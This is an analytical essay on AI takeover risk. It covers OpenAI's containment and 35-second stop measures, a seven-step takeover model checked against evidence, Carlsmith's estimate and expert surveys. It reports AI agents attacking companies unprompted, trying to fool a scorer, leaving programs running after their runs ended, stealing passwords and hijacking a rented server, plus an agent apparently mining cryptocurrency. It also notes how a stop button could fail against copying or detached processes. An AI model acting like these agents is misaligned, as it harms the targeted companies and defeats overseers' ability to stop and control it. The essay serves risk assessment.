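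OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the newer measures. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

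In 35 seconds, a thief with a ten-gigabit connection could copy about 44 gigabytes, or 4 per cent of the one-terabyte file used as an example earlier. Deciding to give the order takes longer. In August, OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. A thief could copy the whole file in 13 minutes, so the automatic stop would matter more than the button in an emergency like that.

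Stopping a model also doesn't necessarily stop programs it has already started. In July, some agents set up programs that would send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had finished. If an agent had started copying a file from one outside computer to another, stopping the agent might not stop the transfer. The button works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it couldn't stop a copy that had already escaped.

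### The record and the seven steps

| Step | Seen by early December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A system far beyond human ability | In part | AI beats experts at some tasks, but not at nearly all intellectual work |
| 2. Goals its makers didn't intend | In part | Agents attacked companies nobody had told them to attack, but showed no clear long-term goal |
| 3. Acting to prevent shutdown or retraining | Only in staged tests | The July agents tried to fool a scorer, and some ended their own runs |
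| 4. Copying itself beyond its maker's control | Only in staged tests | Breakouts, but no known theft by a model of its own weights |
| 5. Gaining money, helpers and hardware | In part | Stolen passwords, hijacked computers and hundreds of cooperating agents, but no known income |
| 6. No longer needing people | No | People still run the power stations, chip factories and data centres |
| 7. Expanding until people die | No | Nothing comparable |

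The strongest evidence for step 5 comes from the July attack. The agents took over a customer's rented computer at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. Some stopped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and other access that might help the group later. This roughly fits the prediction of instrumental convergence, though on a small scale and over a few days.

The evidence that an agent sought money is weaker. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) relays a report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team noticed that an agent in training was producing network traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, although no prompt had asked for it. They first mistook the traffic for an ordinary security breach. The account is secondhand, from a political commentary site, and traffic that looks like mining doesn't show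 that the agent earned anything.

For step 3, the July agents' behavior is some evidence against a simple wish to survive. If each had cared most about continuing to run, the recruiters would have had trouble persuading any of them to end their runs early. But Bostrom argues that an agent will protect its goals, which may not require protecting itself. An agent that gives up its own run to help others reach the same goal fits this argument, and would be harder to control than one that only wanted to keep running.

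The lack of any known escape is also weaker evidence than the lack of robot factories, because an escaped copy of an AI would be harder to notice than an AI covering farmland with solar panels. After first seeing the message board, OpenAI took almost two months to understand what its agents were doing, even though they were running on its own computers. A single stolen copy, running quietly on a rented server and paying its bills, might go unnoticed for longer.

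## Expert surveys and probability estimates

No AI takeover has ever happened, so people estimate its probability by judgement rather than from past frequency. Some break the event into steps and guess the probability of each, while others give a single overall figure.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the best-known step-by-step estimate. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

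| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
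| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the answer to 5 per cent and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the premises.

His result is very sensitive to changes in the premises:

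| Premises changed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 and 2 raised to 100% | 10% |
| 3 and 5 raised to 80% | 21% |
| 3 and 4 lowered to 10% | 0.2% |

The row with premises 1 and 2 at 100 per cent is probably the best starting point in late 2026. AI agents already plan over many hours and beat experts at some kinds of research, and companies are spending heavily on better ones. Setting both premises to 100 per cent doubles Carlsmith's original figure, even without new evidence about whether AI would seek power.

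### Whether the steps make the answer too low

Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought 5 per cent was far too low an estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people like to sound reasonably uncertain about each step, so they choose probabilities near 50 per cent, and the number of steps then largely determines the answer. Three steps at 50 per cent give 12.5 per cent, and six give 1.6 per cent.

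People also tend to underestimate how closely the steps are connected. Suppose that making AI safe is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of three bad steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step has a 50 per cent chance when considered alone, but the chance of all three is much higher than 12.5 per cent:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5 per cent

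Somebody who sees the first bad step happen should therefore become much more pessimistic about the next two.

Soares's own figures came to 77 per cent for a three-premise version of the argument and 69 per cent for all six premises. So the extra steps lowered even his estimate, though he was trying to guard against this.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against it too, by writing the three-premise version and checking that it also gave about 5 per cent. In his replies to Soares, he says that some predictions do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks an AI catastrophe needs at least two or three, since someone has to build the AI and people then have to fail to control it. But he accepts that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to go on to disempower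 humanity than his figures imply.

Soares suggests breaking survival into steps too. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying invented probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these conditions gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. That is a good answer, and it also shows that someone can make either survival or doom look unlikely by listing conditions that must all be met for it to happen.

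### Whether the premises are too easy to accept

Thorstad's doubts about extreme misalignment would lower the estimate, because they apply to premises 3 and 4. Other philosophers dispute premise 1 or deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe.

Thorstad doesn't give his own probabilities, but a reader convinced by him might lower premises 3 and 4 to 10 per cent each and arrive at 0.2 per cent overall. Soares's estimate from the same six premises is more than 300 times higher. Listing the premises helps show where two people disagree, but multiplying their probabilities doesn't settle who is right.

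### What researchers said in 2023

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

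One group of AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Professional forecasters made the same mistake in 1982, when those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone.

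Journalists and campaigners can fairly report this survey as either "researchers put the risk at 5 per cent" or "up to half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk". According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the figure as 38 per cent and notes that the question assumed people would develop AI that beats humans at every task.

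The answers are also old. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Many respondents have probably also changed their minds about the risk since then.

### The forecasters who didn't converge

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on various dangers and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to talk, compete in teams for prizes and arrive at similar answers.

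In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar gives median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. Excluding seven participants who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

The AI experts and the superforecasters each had reasons to doubt the other group's judgement. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers, so the experts' worry may have come before their expertise. The superforecasters had earned their title on questions that resolved within a year or so, mostly about politics and economics, where things usually change slowly. They may have learned to expect slow change, which can be a handicap in a fast-moving field. They gave AI only about a 2 per cent chance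 of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts did slightly better, but both groups were badly wrong, and a forecast about an exam is weak evidence of how well either group can predict extinction.

Earlier estimates may have influenced the participants too. The material they received on AI risk listed seven previous forecasts, and four of those were exactly 5 per cent.

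The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups started about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much. They looked for events in the next few years that might bring them closer, but one of the best they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one point.

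The sceptics and the worried group were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This suggests that they disagreed largely about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm. But the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm than the shorter-term one, which could partly explain why the sceptics gave it a higher probability.

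### The panels of 2025 and 2026

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. Asking the same people repeatedly makes it easier to see when they change their minds. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their medians:

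| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. AI has already gone beyond the slow scenario in mathematics and software, though not in physical work, so the right-hand column now seems more relevant. Some panellists gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act before a disaster on this scale.

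*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years from AI with dangerous capabilities.

Most of the difference probably comes from how each survey defines a catastrophe. For Saeri and colleagues, it could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something like the collapse of democracy worldwide. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $160 billion of damage by Carlsmith's figures, would qualify. For the other panel, a catastrophe meant more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the institute reports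 medians.

Estimates depend as much on who is surveyed as on how the outcome is defined. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. Critics in the comments point out that the organisers had invited people from a fairly narrow intellectual circle. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly changed version of a question from the 2023 survey of researchers. Their median was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median, but they had chosen to attend an event on AI risk.

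Several people at the summit also distinguished between extinction and losing control. One put extinction below 10 per cent but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In the discussion, another commenter put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at 35 per cent and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's more recent guess that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. Those figures imply about a 9 per cent chance that a takeover will both happen in the next ten years and lead to extinction.

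*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The survey shows widespread worry, but a researcher could favour slowing or stopping this work while putting the chance of a takeover at 2 per cent.

### Individual estimates

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as adding that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems in charge would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

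In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) reports that he told most of his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of their death. Cancer kills roughly one Canadian in four, so this implies a lifetime risk above 25 per cent for the typical listener.

He gave more exact figures on a podcast a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the chance of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that building superintelligence at full speed within the year would bring a more than 30 per cent chance of a takeover that year.

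The estimate in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) assumes that AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A steady risk of 10 per cent a year would come to only 27 per cent over three years, so Christiano must expect the risk to grow or think that inaction would make it much worse.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are good evidence that AI is quickly becoming more capable, but they provide little evidence of what it would do with its abilities.

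Other researchers at AI companies have given high figures too, some of which appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). They are hard to compare because the questions differ:

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date |
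| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |

Lists of probability estimates often omit the outcome each estimate refers to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes Paul Christiano's figure of 46 per cent in a list of estimates of extinction risk, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave 46 per cent as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent in the same post.

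In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and found that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These employees may have seen models that outside experts haven't, so their worry is worth taking seriously. But two dozen sources can't show what share of the companies' thousands of employees agrees. A model can also be unsafe to release because criminals would use it to hack into hospitals, even if it would never try to take over.

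### People who put the risk very low

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists an estimate of less than 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun has argued that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and that an intelligent machine needn't share this desire. He also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

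His argument about evolution counts against the idea that an intelligent machine would want power for its own sake. It doesn't rebut the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a desire. The comparison with jet engines is stronger if early failures are small enough to learn from. OpenAI learned something from the attack on Hugging Face, but not enough to prevent another breach. An estimate as low as one in ten thousand requires great confidence that such learning will keep working with much more capable systems.

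Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many similar houses, but there is no comparable record for AI takeovers. The objection also applies to very low figures, since without such a record there are no better grounds for 0.01 per cent than for 10 per cent. Narayanan still co-authored Murphy and colleagues' paper, which collects forecasts that people can check, such as how much electricity AI will use by 2030.

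### The question nobody asked

None of these surveys asked how likely an AI is to copy itself across the internet, take over and then cover the land with machines. Saeri and colleagues came closest, because their category of dangerous capabilities includes AI that spreads itself. But the experts gave one figure for the whole category, which also includes seven other capabilities, among them deception, persuasion and weapons development. Carlsmith mentions that backup copies might make an AI impossible to remove, but none of his premises requires the AI to escape.

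An estimate of the probability of AI takeover includes cases like *AI 2027*, where the AI never has to escape. It excludes cases where an AI spreads widely without taking over, as might happen with the kind of botnet Amodei fears. The chance of an AI spreading by itself could therefore be higher or lower than the chance of a takeover. The full scenario requires both, so it can't be more likely than a takeover, but nobody has surveyed experts on how much less likely it is.
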